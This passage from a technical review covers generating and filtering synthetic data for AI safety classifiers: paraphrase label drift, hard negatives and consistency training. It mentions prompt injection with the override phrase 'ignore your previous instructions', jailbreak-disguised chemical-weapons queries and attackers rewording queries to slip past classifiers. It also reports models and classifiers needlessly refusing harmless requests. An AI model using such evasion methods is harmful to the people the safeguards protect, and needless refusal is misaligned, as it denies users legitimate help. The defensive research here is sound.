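| Fine-tuned Mistral, 5 epochs | 0.672 | 0.835 | 0.713 | 0.541 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral with extra GPT-written examples, 5 epochs | 0.667 | 0.802 | 0.702 | 0.788 |

Fine-tuning helped a lot with sexual content but only a little with violence. The mixture contained no self-harm examples, and more training on it made the self-harm score worse. Adding harmful examples written by a GPT model to the fine-tuning data raised that score sharply. Using a mixture also mattered. Data from Mistral fine-tuned on hate speech alone gave a hate score of at most 0.590, lower than the score for the model that was only prompted.

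The main comparison has no classifier trained on the human-labelled data alone, so it ranks the generators without showing how much any of them helped. Fine-tuning a generator also requires harmful examples, which were scarce to begin with. *ToxiLab* used 3,000 harmful and 3,000 harmless examples, which a team with a new category won't have. Longer training led to duplicates and memorised phrases. Some output was noise, and in one case the model wrote that it would like to insult the reader but had to remain polite. Training on that sentence with the label "toxic" would teach a classifier to flag polite text.

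Like Anthropic, Ilin and colleagues at Apple avoided refusals by generating unsafe queries with a model that had no refusal training. But they generated the safe queries with safety-trained models. If the two kinds of model write differently, the classifier can partly separate safe from unsafe queries by detecting which kind wrote them. That shortcut would work well on the generated data but fail on queries written by real users. Ilin and colleagues don't report a test for it.

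### Why use 74 generators?

Ant Group's *SingGuard-NSFA* used 74 open models, which was meant to give more varied topics and phrasing than any single model would. Pairing every model with every narrow risk gave up to 11,840 combinations for user queries and another 1,850 for agents' responses.

Each generator wrote both harmful examples and harmless ones that resembled them. Because its style appears under both labels, identifying the generator helps much less in predicting the label than it might in Apple's data. A large pool of generators also makes refusals less of a problem. Not every model produced a valid harmful example for every risk, but other models could supply the missing ones.

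The second round used accepted examples as seeds and could produce millions of new ones. The team kept about 1,000 per risk and balanced them across the generators, so that models that produced more examples wouldn't dominate the set. With all 74 models contributing, that is 13 or 14 examples per model for each risk. After translation into 132 other languages and several checks, the training set for user queries had 935,405 examples.

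The pool of 74 generators is less varied than it looks, because 30 belong to Alibaba's Qwen family and nine each to the DeepSeek and GLM families. Balancing by model rather than by family therefore gives Qwen models about 41% of the places. The models that labelled and verified the examples were also Qwen models, as were the base models for the classifier, so any blind spot the family shares could pass through every stage.

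The team did not compare the full pool with a smaller one. HarmAug offers some indirect evidence, because Lee and colleagues repeated their experiment with six generators, one at a time. The student's average AUPRC ranged from 0.812 to 0.836, compared with 0.796 without generated data. The smallest generator, Gemma, gave the best result. This suggests that a developer could do well on those test sets with a single small generator, though the experiment didn't test whether mixing the six would have done better.

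## How does paraphrasing work, and when does it change the label?

A developer who has labelled one query by hand can copy its label to every paraphrase, but only if the rewording leaves the label intact. Write $y(x)$ for the label that the taxonomy gives a query $x$, and $T$ for a transformation of the text. $T$ preserves the label of $x$ if

$$y(T(x)) = y(x)$$

A paraphrase can change the meaning slightly and still keep the label. If "Write a text message that tricks someone into giving me their bank code" became a request for an email, it would still be fraud. But losing a single word can change the label. The table shows what common kinds of paraphrase might do to this query.

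| Kind | Possible result | Still unsafe? |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | "Compose a text that fools somebody into handing me their bank code" | Yes |
| Change of tense | "I wrote a text message that tricked someone into giving me their bank code" | Unclear, because it is now a confession and not a request |
| Change of register (how formal the language is) | "need a txt that tricks some1 into giving me their bank code" | Yes |
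| Translation into French | "Écris un SMS qui piège quelqu'un pour obtenir son code bancaire" | Yes |
| Back-translation (into another language and back) | "Write a text message to get someone to give me their bank code" | Probably not |

The back-translated version omits the word "tricks". Someone who wants to repay a friend by bank transfer could type it, but it would enter the training set with the seed's label, "unsafe". Paraphrasing can also make a harmless query look unsafe. If a company asks for a fake bank message for its staff's anti-fraud training and the paraphrase leaves out the training, the query becomes simply a request for a fake bank message.

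Developers often chain these steps. Sharma and colleagues did so, and found that classifiers generally improved as they added more kinds of transformation. But errors add up along the chain. If each of three steps keeps the label 95% of the time, and the steps fail independently, the share of queries that keep it throughout is

$$0.95^3 \approx 0.86$$

If each of three steps preserved the label 95% of the time, and failures were independent, about 14,000 of 100,000 unsafe queries would no longer match their label at the end. To keep 95% after three steps, each step would have to succeed about 98.3% of the time. Independence is a simplification, however. If the same 5% of queries failed at every step, 95% would still survive, but the failures would probably be concentrated among the subtly worded queries that are most important for training a classifier.

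### Two prompts from Apple's pipeline

Ilin and colleagues print two of their rewording prompts. In both, they begin by asking the model to paraphrase a text "while preserving the original meaning and key details", and they forbid new ideas.

The first prompt then instructs the model to replace as many words as possible with synonyms or near synonyms, and some with an offensive homonym, defined as "a word that sounds the same but means something different". The model can't use such homonyms and also preserve the meaning. Ilin and colleagues don't explain the purpose, but one plausible aim is to imitate users who swap in soundalikes to get past a word filter. An unsafe query may still be correctly labelled after the swap if its intent stays recognisable, but an offensive word could make a safe query unsafe under any taxonomy that covers obscenity or hate speech, while its intended label remained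 "safe".

Replacing as many words as possible is risky even without the homonyms. If each near synonym had a 99% chance of keeping the intent, a sentence with ten of them would keep it only about 90% of the time.

The second prompt looks more innocent, since it only changes the tense. But most queries to a chatbot are commands, which have no past tense, so the model has to turn them into something else, such as a report of what the user did. The tense can also be what makes a query harmful. One of Apple's self-harm seeds asks for songs "for when everything feels pointless and empty". With "felt" instead of "feels", it could come from someone looking back on a bad year.

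### How often does rewriting change the label?

Few researchers have measured label drift directly. Jahan, Oussalah and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study on NLP Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection*, expanded several datasets with five methods and checked the first 500 new sentences from each method by hand. Two methods replaced words with related ones, one using WordNet, a hand-built dictionary of word relations, and the other using FastText, which finds words with similar embeddings. In the third, the researchers hid words and the language model BERT filled them in. The other two were back-translation and rewriting by GPT-3.

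The table shows their results for AskFm, a set of about 10,000 posts from a question-and-answer site, of which 1,209 are cyberbullying. Similarity is the average cosine similarity (1 minus the cosine distance) between the embeddings of the original and the new sentence. The last column gives the F1 of a BERT classifier trained on the expanded data.

| Method | Bullying posts that changed label | Harmless posts that changed label | Similarity | Classifier's F1 |
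|---|---|---|---|---|
| No expansion | – | – | – | 0.910 |
| WordNet | 5.0% | 1.0% | 0.94 | 0.911 |
| FastText | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.87 | 0.911 |
| BERT | 5.0% | 1.5% | 0.80 | 0.907 |
| Back-translation | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.94 | 0.915 |
| GPT-3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.95 | 0.925 |

With every method except GPT-3, paraphrasing changed the correct label of bullying posts more often than that of harmless ones. This makes sense because the harm in a post often depends on one or two words. BERT once turned "hate you" into "love you", and back-translation once dropped the word "gay" from a taunt, leaving an ordinary question. A random replacement rarely makes a harmless post abusive. These changes therefore mostly leave harmless text labeled "unsafe", which teaches a classifier to raise false alarms.

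GPT-3 had a near-perfect record of preserving labels, but the researchers had told it whether each sentence was abusive and asked for new sentences that matched that label as well as the meaning. Although other developers can easily do the same, the result is only weak evidence of how well paraphrasing preserves labels when the model isn't given them. The F1 scores also can't show how much drift matters, because the methods produced very different amounts of data and GPT-3's sentences were more varied.

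Even when a paraphrase keeps its label, other content may change. For *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection* (2024), two annotators checked whether 1,120 generated texts were hateful, were realistic and attacked the intended group. One text meant to attack people for their age attacked them for their race. The texts were newly generated, but paraphrasing can introduce the same kind of error. It is harmless if the classifier only labels text as safe or unsafe, but not if it also reports the type of harm. The annotators' judgements also didn't reliably predict which texts would be useful for training. Of the classifiers trained on text from T5, a Google language model, the best one learned from sentences that the annotators never found realistic.

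More recently, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) had uncensored language models rewrite 200 harmful posts from the forum 4chan while keeping the meaning as close as possible. They did this in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* to test whether synthetic text gave the same results as real text in their experiments. OpenAI's Moderation API, a text classifier, still classified 184 of the rewritten posts as harmful, but the other 16 (8%) lost that label. With only 200 posts, sampling error alone makes any rate from about 5% to 13% plausible.

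The API used as the judge is a bigger source of uncertainty. It had also flagged the 200 originals, and some of these were probably borderline posts that it would have cleared after any small change in wording, so 8% may be too high. It may also be too low, because a classifier can keep flagging a post for its slurs after paraphrasing removes the threat. On a separate sample of 600 chatbot responses, the API disagreed with human annotators 19% of the time, which makes an 8% change hard to interpret.

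The choice of generator may matter more than the kind of paraphrase. In their main experiment, Chu and colleagues gave 1,357 harmful texts to nine safety-trained models. On average, the output was still harmful 51% of the time when they asked for a translation into Chinese, and 32% of the time when they asked the models to "polish" the text. For the open model Qwen3, the figures were 96% and 42%. Many of the harmless outputs were presumably refusals, which a developer can filter out easily. But some models declined the original wording and offered a more polite version instead. A paraphrasing step should not produce these polite versions, and they are much harder to spot than refusals.

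### Checking a paraphrase with two models

Developers can check a paraphrase by asking one model whether it means the same as the original and another whether it is still harmful. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this at J.P. Morgan in *INSEP*. They needed varied harmful prompts to develop a defense against attackers who remove a model's refusals by editing its weights, rather than to train a classifier.

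The seed set was 1,627 prompts from public datasets. The open model Qwen2.5-7B wrote three paraphrases of each prompt and also translated the prompts into Chinese, Arabic and Japanese and back. A candidate was kept only if a Qwen2.5-7B judge rated it equivalent to the original and the guard model Llama Guard 3 still classified it as unsafe. The final set had 5,056 prompts. If that includes the originals, and every prompt went through all three languages, about a third of the 9,762 candidates were kept. The rest presumably failed a check or duplicated another prompt.

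The two checks catch different mistakes. A judge of equivalence may accept a softened query because the topic and most of the details are the same. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) shows that a text's label can change while its content is preserved. It describes a pipeline in which a language model deliberately removes the hate from a text and then verifies that the content is still there. The guard model catches softened queries, but it may accept a paraphrase that asks for a different kind of harm, which the judge of equivalence should reject.

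Both checks can still fail on the same paraphrase. In Brugere and colleagues' pipeline, the same model writes and judges the paraphrases, so it may miss the difference between "tricks someone into giving" and "gets someone to give" at both steps. Llama Guard 3 might flag the softened query anyway because it mentions a bank code.

The guard model also biases the data by removing every paraphrase it doesn't flag as harmful, including cleverly worded ones that are harmful. A new classifier trained on the remaining paraphrases would have no examples of harmful queries that the guard model misses. This matters less for INSEP, but those queries are some of the most useful examples for training a safety classifier.

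Adding more judges doesn't solve the hardest cases. *PersonaHate* (2026), a pipeline for generating hate speech examples, uses several judges but still lists implicit hate, reclaimed slurs, quotation and counterspeech (replies that oppose hate) as limitations. Small changes in wording matter most in these texts. For example, a victim's complaint that quotes an insult can become abuse if a paraphrase drops the quotation marks.

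### Checking the answers instead

Another approach is to give both the original query and the paraphrase to a model without refusal training and compare the responses. If the original gets harmful instructions and the paraphrase gets only general information, the paraphrase has probably lost the harmful intent.

Sharma and colleagues recommend a simple version of this check for generated attacks, and they also used it to clean their classifiers' test prompts. They disguised ten questions about chemical weapons with translations, ciphers, rewordings and known jailbreaks. They then discarded every version that no longer got a harmful answer from such a model, using language models to judge the answers. Otherwise, the classifier would have been credited for blocking disguised queries that had become harmless.

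They compared answers more closely to judge whether an attack on the protected system had worked. A language model first wrote a rubric for each question from the unprotected model's answers to the plain version. An attack counted as successful only if its answer covered at least 25% of the rubric's topics, included at least two distinct harmful ones and answered the original question. Other developers could use a similar rubric to compare the answers to a seed and its paraphrase.

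An earlier test with human attackers shows how much meaning rewording can remove. Sharma and colleagues paid people to get harmful answers past the classifiers, and some replaced the name of a dangerous substance with a bland general term. The researchers later sent a random sample of the attackers' queries to a model with no safety training. Only about 16% got an answer with at least half the detail that the plain question would have got. The researchers think the attackers had changed the meaning of the questions to avoid the classifiers. An ordinary paraphrasing model should change the meaning much less, because it isn't under the same pressure to sound harmless.

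Comparing answers works best when the harm lies in the information requested. It is much less useful for hate speech or for Apple's music requests, where the answer to a query about self-harm may be an ordinary playlist. The result also depends on the answering model. If the model can't read a cipher, a harmful query written in it will look harmless, and if the model guesses at the intent, it may write a scam message in response to a softened query. Long answers can score well on a rubric by mentioning many topics without giving usable instructions. The method also needs at least one full answer and one judgement per paraphrase, which becomes expensive for 100,000 paraphrases.

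### Checking embedding similarity

The test that takes the least compute compares the embeddings of a query and its paraphrase and discards the pair if they are too far apart. Jahan and colleagues set the minimum cosine similarity at 0.90. For the sentence "He is gay", FastText produced "brave" and "sunny" as replacements for the last word. The filter removed the resulting sentences, which had similarities of 0.70 and 0.74, and kept "He is queer", which had a similarity of 0.93.

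When the researchers applied the filter to the combined output of the four older methods, only 0.4% of the bullying posts on AskFm changed label. The true rate may be higher, because they chose the filter's threshold by checking the first 500 posts at each setting and seem to have measured label changes on the same part of the data.

The table above gives another reason for caution, because the WordNet sentences changed label more than three times as often as the back-translated ones, even though both sets were equally similar to their originals on average (0.94). Embeddings capture a sentence's general topic well, but changing the one word that decides the label may barely change the embedding. For example, "Write a text that warns someone about giving out their bank code" shares its topic and most of its words with the version that asks for a text to trick someone.

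The filter accepts nonsense too. In a dataset of quiz questions, it accepted "what fowl growled at claw across the chinese year of the monkey?" as a paraphrase, with a similarity of 0.92. It also reduces variety, because a good paraphrase in completely different words can score below the threshold. Jahan and colleagues' filtered data occupied only about 5% more of the embedding space than the original posts, compared with 19% for GPT-3's unfiltered sentences. Rad and colleagues instead used an embedding check to reject rewrites that were too similar to the original.

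### Training on paraphrases without labels

Paraphrases are also useful when nobody has labelled the original. In consistency training, a classifier learns to give the same answer to two versions of an unlabelled query. This suits companies that have plenty of text but can afford to label only a little of it.

Dinută, Sîrbu and Rebedea (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation*, tested three methods of this kind. The simplest, FixMatch, works as follows. The classifier first reads an unlabelled query $u$ with little or no change. If it is confident enough, its answer $\hat{y}$ becomes a provisional label. The classifier then reads a more heavily reworded version, $T(u)$, and training pushes it towards the same answer. For $N$ unlabelled queries, the loss is

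$$\ell_u = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{u} \mathbb{1}[\text{confidence on } u > \tau] \times \bigl(-\ln p(\hat{y} \mid T(u))\bigr)$$

The term in square brackets is 1 if the classifier's confidence exceeds the threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. The total training loss is the ordinary loss on the labelled examples plus this loss multiplied by a chosen weight.

Suppose the threshold is 0.95. If the classifier gives the fraud query a 97% probability of being unsafe, "unsafe" becomes the provisional label. If it gives the paraphrase a probability of only 60%, the loss is $-\ln 0.6 \approx 0.51$, and training raises that probability. If it had given the original only 80%, the pair would have added nothing to the loss. The method requires no human label, but it assumes that $y(T(u)) = y(u)$. If the paraphrase is harmless because it dropped the word "tricks", the classifier learns to flag a harmless request.

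Dinută and colleagues compared two ways of rewording prompts. The first translated them into Russian, German, French or Romanian and back. The second used two uncensored language models to replace words or phrases that had a harmful connotation with alternatives that kept the malicious intent, and to lightly paraphrase the rest. The researchers trained the classifier, a language model with about 180 million parameters, on prompts from WildGuardMix, of which either 200 or 2,000 were labelled and the other 75,000 or so were not. The table shows its F1 on harmful prompts, averaged over three random choices of the labelled examples. Aegis 2.0 is another public safety dataset.

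| Labels | Training | WildGuardMix | OpenAI Moderation | Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Labelled prompts only | 0.748 | 0.531 | 0.642 |
| 200 | FixMatch, back-translation | 0.746 | 0.544 | 0.546 |
| 200 | FixMatch, intent-preserving rewrites | 0.783 | 0.544 | 0.670 |
| 2,000 | Labelled prompts only | 0.828 | 0.659 | 0.769 |
| 2,000 | FixMatch, back-translation | 0.846 | 0.628 | 0.749 |
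| 2,000 | FixMatch, intent-preserving rewrites | 0.854 | 0.595 | 0.776 |

With 200 labels, the intent-preserving rewrites raised F1 by 1 to 4 points on all three test sets. Back-translation made no difference on WildGuardMix and lowered F1 by almost 10 points on Aegis 2.0. The researchers found that its output was either too close to the original or, for languages such as Russian, a completely different text. They didn't measure how often either method changed the label, so the rewrites' better results may also be partly due to their greater variety.

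With 2,000 labels, the rewrites still helped on WildGuardMix, the source of the training prompts, but made almost no difference on Aegis 2.0 and lowered F1 on OpenAI Moderation by more than 6 points. Dinută and colleagues suggest that the classifier was too small to generalise well and that the unlabelled prompts should have come from more than one dataset. The second explanation fits the results in the table, since training on 75,000 prompts from a single source could easily make a classifier rely on that source's style.

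On WildGuardMix itself, MultiMatch, a more elaborate method in which three parts of the classifier compare their provisional labels, scored 0.856 with 2,000 labels and intent-preserving rewrites. The same classifier scored 0.870 with labels for all 77,000 prompts.

Results were less consistent for chatbot responses, which are longer than prompts. With 200 labels, back-translation often did better than the rewrites, apparently because the small models that wrote them struggled to paraphrase long texts and produced noise. With 2,000 labels, the rewrites did better in most comparisons. On XSTest, a set of prompts designed to reveal needless refusals, MultiMatch scored 0.672 with rewrites and 0.557 with back-translation, against 0.641 when trained on the labelled responses alone.

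## How are harmless examples made, so that the classifier does not just learn keywords?

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on 1,000 fraud queries that all mention a bank code and 1,000 harmless queries about recipes, homework and travel. The rule "flag anything that mentions a bank code" labels all 2,000 correctly. That rule is much easier to learn than the idea of fraud, so the classifier will probably learn something close to it. It will then flag "Write a text message warning my grandmother about texts that ask for her bank code", and it may miss "Get her to read me the six digits".

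If developers then add 1,000 harmless queries that mention a bank code, only half the queries with those words are unsafe. A classifier that relied only on those words could do no better than give each query a 0.5 probability of being unsafe. Its loss would be $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.69$ per query, and it could reduce that only by using the rest of the sentence. Developers call harmless queries that look like harmful ones "hard negatives".

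One pair of queries isn't enough, because the classifier can still learn a different keyword from it. In the running example, only the harmful query contains "tricks" and only the harmless one contains "warning". A classifier that learned those two words would flag "What tricks do scammers use to get bank codes?" and pass "Write a fake fraud warning that gets her to send me her bank code". The hard negatives have to vary enough that no single word predicts the label.

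Some classifiers do rely on keywords in practice. *InjecGuard* (2024) examined classifiers that detect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions to take over a chatbot. Such attacks often contain the word "ignore", as in "ignore your previous instructions". Two leading classifiers flagged a harmless sentence containing the word, and one of them gave "ignore" far too much weight relative to the rest of the sentence.

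The researchers then built NotInject, a test set of harmless prompts with one, two or three such trigger words. More recent guard models do fairly well on it, but some still flag prompts because of these words. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the false-positive rate of IBM's Granite guard rose from 1.77% with one trigger word to 10.62% with three, and that of Qwen3Guard rose from zero to 3.54%. The counts are small (10.62% is 12 out of 113 prompts). ShieldGemma flagged no prompts, but NotInject contains no attacks, so a classifier that couldn't detect prompt injection at all would also get a perfect score.

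### Writing harmful and harmless queries in pairs

The most direct way to keep the classifier from just learning keywords is to have the generator write harmful and harmless examples together, as in *SingGuard-NSFA*. Ant Group prompted the generator for pairs of realistic examples that share surface features, with a clear difference between the harmful example and the harmless one.

The harmful and harmless examples in a good pair may differ by only a few words, so a program that removes near-duplicates might delete one of them. Ant Group's team therefore looked for near-duplicates only among examples with the same label.

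Hard negatives made up only part of the harmless data. The system has a small classifier for each broad type of risk, and the team allowed up to three negatives per harmful example. Hard negatives could not outnumber the harmful examples. The remaining places went to harmful examples of other types and to ordinary safe text, in equal shares where supply allowed. With $P$ harmful examples and $H$ hard negatives, the limit for each of those two groups was

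$$\frac{3P - H}{2}$$

For resource abuse (requests that waste an agent's computing power), there were 13,477 harmful examples and the same number of hard negatives. For malicious code, there were 147,935 harmful examples but only 46,562 hard negatives, so generating examples in pairs doesn't guarantee balanced training data. Harmful examples of other types can be used as negatives only when a classifier has a single type of harm to detect, because a bank scam labelled "safe" would be an error in a general safety classifier's training data.

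Astroware applied the same idea in *HaloGuard 1.0*, giving every harmful subcategory a harmless "mirror" that keeps the topic and vocabulary but changes the intent. The company traces the method to earlier research on tasks such as sentiment analysis, where classifiers trained on ordinary texts failed on lightly edited versions with the opposite label. Astroware bases its mirrors on legitimate uses such as teaching, journalism and security work, rather than editing a few words, so that each one is something a real user might ask.

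Mirrors address false alarms near the boundary between harmful and harmless content, but most user requests are unrelated to harmful topics. A classifier trained only on fraud and fraud prevention would have no examples of recipes or travel plans. Seventeen of HaloGuard's 46 constitution files therefore cover ordinary harmless content.

If a developer translates only the harmful queries, to catch attackers who switch languages, the classifier may also learn to treat a language such as Swahili as a sign of harm. Astroware avoided this by including both harmful and harmless queries in each of its 46 languages.

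### Harmless queries with alarming words

Another approach starts from the alarming words themselves. IBM trained its guard models on harmless prompts from ten families taken from the XSTest set (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024, *Granite Guardian*). The examples in this table are illustrations, not prompts from IBM's data.

| Family | Harmless example |
|---|---|
| Homonyms | "How do I kill a Python process?" |
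| Figurative language | "How do I kill it at my job interview?" |
| Safe targets | "How do I destroy an old bank card?" |
| Safe contexts | "How do I rob the bank in this video game?" |
| Definitions | "What does phishing mean?" |
| Real discrimination, nonsense group | "Should banks refuse loans to people who wear blue socks?" |
| Nonsense discrimination, real group | "Why can't Irish people use green pens?" |
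| Historical events | "How did Charles Ponzi's scheme work?" |
| Privacy, public information | "What is the US president's salary?" |
| Privacy, fictional people | "What is Sherlock Holmes's address?" |

IBM used two versions of Mixtral to write harmless requests. In the prompt, IBM explained that some requests seem harmful only because of a word, such as "How do I smash a ball in tennis?" It then described one family of these requests and asked for five new ones.

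Some of these families are much closer to real harm than others. A classifier can learn from the tennis question that "smash" can be innocent, but the question is easy to classify under any realistic policy. The question about Ponzi is harder, because a request for help setting up a Ponzi scheme could use nearly the same words. A developer who relies mostly on homonyms may therefore get a classifier that allows violent verbs but still flags every question about fraud.

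The families also omit some kinds of trigger word entirely. None covers prompt injection, which may be one reason the Granite guard did poorly on NotInject.

An example that is harmless under one policy can be harmful under another. Padhi and colleagues give "How can I figure out the pin code to a phone?" as a harmful prompt, although someone locked out of their own phone might ask it. A developer with a more permissive taxonomy would use the same question as a hard negative.

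### Pushing safe queries over the line

Chu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *TWGuard*, worked in the opposite direction, making harmful queries from safe ones. The team at Chunghwa Telecom wanted a classifier suited to the way people write in Taiwan. Their seeds were 882 real prompts to a Taiwanese chatbot. Automatic toxicity scores had flagged these prompts for review, but human annotators had judged them safe. An uncensored model then wrote three harmful variants of each prompt. In the running example, the warning to a grandmother might become a fake warning that asks her to reply with the code.

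People checked all the variants, presumably 2,646, and accepted only 633 as unsafe, so about three quarters of the queries that the model wrote as harmful did not meet the team's definition. If the team had trusted the intended labels, most of the new "unsafe" examples would have taught the classifier to raise false alarms.

The variants also addressed the risk that a classifier would learn to treat the style of an online forum as a sign of harm. Of the 669 harmful prompts that people had found in the original data, 621 came from the forum and 48 from the chatbot.

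The researchers compared training sets with and without the variants. The table converts their rates into counts on the test set, which had 532 safe and 133 unsafe prompts.

| Training set | Examples | False alarms | Missed harmful prompts | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half unsafe, no variants | 1,078 | 9 | 3 | 0.952 |
| Half unsafe, with variants | 2,336 | 5 | 5 | 0.950 |
| 7% unsafe, with variants | 16,267 | 1 | 8 | 0.970 |

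With the variants, the classifier raised four fewer false alarms and missed two more harmful prompts. These differences are too small to prove much, and the training set had also more than doubled in size. The nearly unchanged AUPRC suggests that the classifier became more cautious about flagging rather than better at ranking harmful prompts above safe ones. Adding thousands of ordinary safe prompts (last row) had a similar effect.

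It is also unclear whether the classifier was trained on both prompts in each pair. Chu, Wang and Huang write that the safe examples in the final dataset came from prompts with low toxicity scores, which may exclude the seeds. If so, the training data included the harmful variants but not the safe prompts they were made from, and lacked much of the intended contrast.

### Swapping identity terms

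The names of groups of people can also become keywords. If hateful queries in the training data mention Muslims more often than harmless queries do, a classifier may flag any question about Islam. For *ShieldGemma*, Google's team changed the identity term in examples and kept the label, whereas paired generation keeps the words and changes the label.

A language model looked for terms related to gender, race, ethnicity, sexual orientation or religion. The pipeline then picked another term from the same category at random, and a model rewrote the text with the new term while preserving the meaning and grammar. For example, "Plan a menu for a Muslim wedding" might become "Plan a menu for a Hindu wedding", still with the label "safe". Human auditors removed bad examples, and the rest kept their original labels.

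If each group appears equally often under both labels, its name no longer helps the classifier predict the label. But the method assumes that the swap never changes the correct label, which isn't always true. A gay man who calls his friends "queer" is probably using a reclaimed word, while the same sentence from a straight man could be an insult. Google's team acknowledges that labels may still be inconsistent after a swap. They don't report a comparison between classifiers trained with and without the swapped examples, so readers can't tell how much fairer the swaps made the classifier.

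### How much does harmless data help?

The best controlled evidence comes from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Sharma and colleagues retrained their chemical-weapons classifiers without the data generated from the harmless constitution, a list of permitted topics. The training data for both versions included the same pool of ordinary harmless inputs and outputs.

Including the harmless-constitution data improved robustness, meaning the ability to catch jailbreaks at a fixed limit on false positives, by "over 40%". Sharma and colleagues don't specify in the text whether this is a gain in percentage points or a relative gain. A gain of 40 points would raise robustness from 50% to 90%, for example, while a relative gain of 40% would raise it to 70%.

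Harmless examples help a classifier catch harmful queries because they let the developer set a lower threshold for flagging. Suppose a developer tolerates false alarms on 5% of harmless test queries, and the classifier scores many harmless questions about bank codes at 0.9. The developer then has to set the threshold above 0.9, so the classifier misses a real fraud query that scores 0.85. If training on better harmless examples lowers the harmless scores to 0.3, the developer can set the threshold at 0.4 and catch the fraud query.

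The researchers also divided the harmless constitution into three groups of topics and removed one at a time:

- Harmless chemistry includes household products, cooking and school experiments.
- Harmless topics outside chemistry include gardening advice, but also "purification of natural gas" and "scaling up production of agriculture", which share words with the rules on chemical weapons.
- Harmful topics outside chemistry include phishing and counterfeit money. They count as harmless here because this classifier is meant to detect only chemical weapons.

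Removing any of the groups made the classifiers worse, especially the one that reads responses. No single group mattered most for both classifiers. Each removal also left less training data, and the researchers don't report adding replacement examples, so some of the decline may come from having less data.

### From 44% refusals to a usable system

Anthropic's first prototype raised many false alarms, refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chatbot site. Its designers had put robustness first in both its design and its thresholds.

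The improved method had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% with the same constitution. This improvement can't all be credited to harmless data, because the prototype already had some harmless examples in its training set and the team changed many things at once. Besides greatly expanding the harmless constitution, they recalibrated the thresholds, used more training data and more kinds of transformation, chose better training settings and switched to a different base model. The ablation shows that the harmless constitution matters, but not how much of the drop from 44% it explains.

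The later chemical-weapons system still wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, an expert-level science test, compared with 1.5% of those in MMLU, a broad and much easier academic test. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's limited understanding, and larger classifiers did generally make fewer such mistakes at the same level of robustness. Gaps in the data could also contribute, since much of the harmless constitution covers everyday and school chemistry.

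### How close to the boundary is too close?

Developers disagree about how similar hard negatives should be to harmful queries. Ant Group's team considers those closest to the boundary between harmless and harmful the most informative. Sharma and colleagues recommend checking that harmless queries from automated red-teaming, in which a model writes attacks, are not close to that boundary.

Their advice comes from preliminary experiments for the chemical-weapons system. To balance the generated attacks, they had a model write harmless questions about the same dangerous topics, such as "What is sarin gas?" and "Are chemical weapons banned under international law?" These examples were so similar to the prohibited categories that they made the training data noisier, so the team left out all the red-teaming data, including the attacks.

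But the same kind of data had improved the earlier system, which had a different constitution. Neither finding comes with a detailed comparison, so the evidence against very close negatives is suggestive at best.

When an example is labelled "safe", training pushes the classifier's raw score towards "safe" in proportion to the probability of "unsafe" that the classifier currently assigns. If it assigns 0.01 to a gardening question and 0.8 to a message warning a grandmother about a scam, the warning pushes 80 times as hard. This is why close negatives, which are harmless examples that resemble harmful ones, are so useful. But if the generator mistakenly produces a real scam under the label "safe", the classifier may assign it 0.95, and that example pushes even harder in the wrong direction.

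Hard negatives should ideally share the wording of harmful queries but have an obviously innocent purpose. The warning to a grandmother, for example, shares most of its words with a scam, but nobody would dispute its label. A request for a fake bank message to train a company's staff also resembles a scam, but reasonable people could disagree about whether to allow it. Such disputed cases are useful only once somebody has settled their labels.

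Recent tests of this question mostly involve chat models that learn when to refuse, which is a similar but not identical problem. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) found that models are most likely to refuse harmless prompts whose internal representations lie close to those of harmful prompts. The researchers therefore selected training prompts near the boundary between the two.

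*Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) tested boundary pairs on a model meant to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer ordinary questions about politics. After training only on harmful political prompts and refusals, Qwen3-8B refused 74% of the safe prompts in XSTest, up from 2% before training. Those prompts aren't about politics, so leaving out harmless examples can make a model refuse safe requests well beyond the topic it was trained on.

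The team then generated pairs of queries on the same political topic, one to refuse and one to answer. The table shows the effect of adding these pairs, measured on 1,539 new pairs.

| | Without boundary data | With boundary data |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts refused | 32.94% | 4.16% |
| Harmful prompts refused | 91.88% | 87.72% |

The model needlessly refused about 443 fewer prompts, but it also failed to refuse 64 more harmful ones. That trade-off may be acceptable for a political chatbot, but it might not be for a classifier meant to stop chemical weapons.

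López-Ávila and colleagues also made 11,955 harmless prompts that only sound dangerous, much like those in IBM's ten families. Training on these prompts mainly reduced refusals of other alarming-sounding prompts, while training on the pairs mainly helped with harmless prompts near the political boundary. The training sets weren't perfectly matched, so the comparison can't isolate the cause, but it suggests that developers need both kinds of example.

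If all the harmful examples are disguised, a classifier may learn to flag the disguise instead of the harm. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained chat models on the hardest half of a pool of disguised harmful prompts. To limit needless refusals, it also built a training set that alternates these prompts with an equal number of harmless ones in a similar adversarial style. The same precaution makes sense for a classifier.

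## Which generated examples should be thrown away?

A generator asked for a million queries also returns broken text, refusals, repeats and mislabeled queries. Developers usually remove the obvious failures first because the later filters take more computation. A program can reject a badly formatted reply almost instantly, but finding the queries that a classifier can't fit requires training one.

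Filters also delete good queries, usually without anyone noticing. This mistake is harder to spot than keeping a bad query, which stays in the training set, where somebody may still find it.

### Broken text, refusals and off-topic queries

Apple prompts the generator to reply in JSON, a structured text format, with a single field for the query. A program can discard any reply that doesn't fit the format, but this check doesn't show whether the query makes sense. Ilin and colleagues trained a generator with reinforcement learning, and when it drifted too far from the original model, some of its outputs were rows of number signs or the word "and" scattered among stray quotation marks. Another repeated, in decent English, that some unspecified code was good enough for now.

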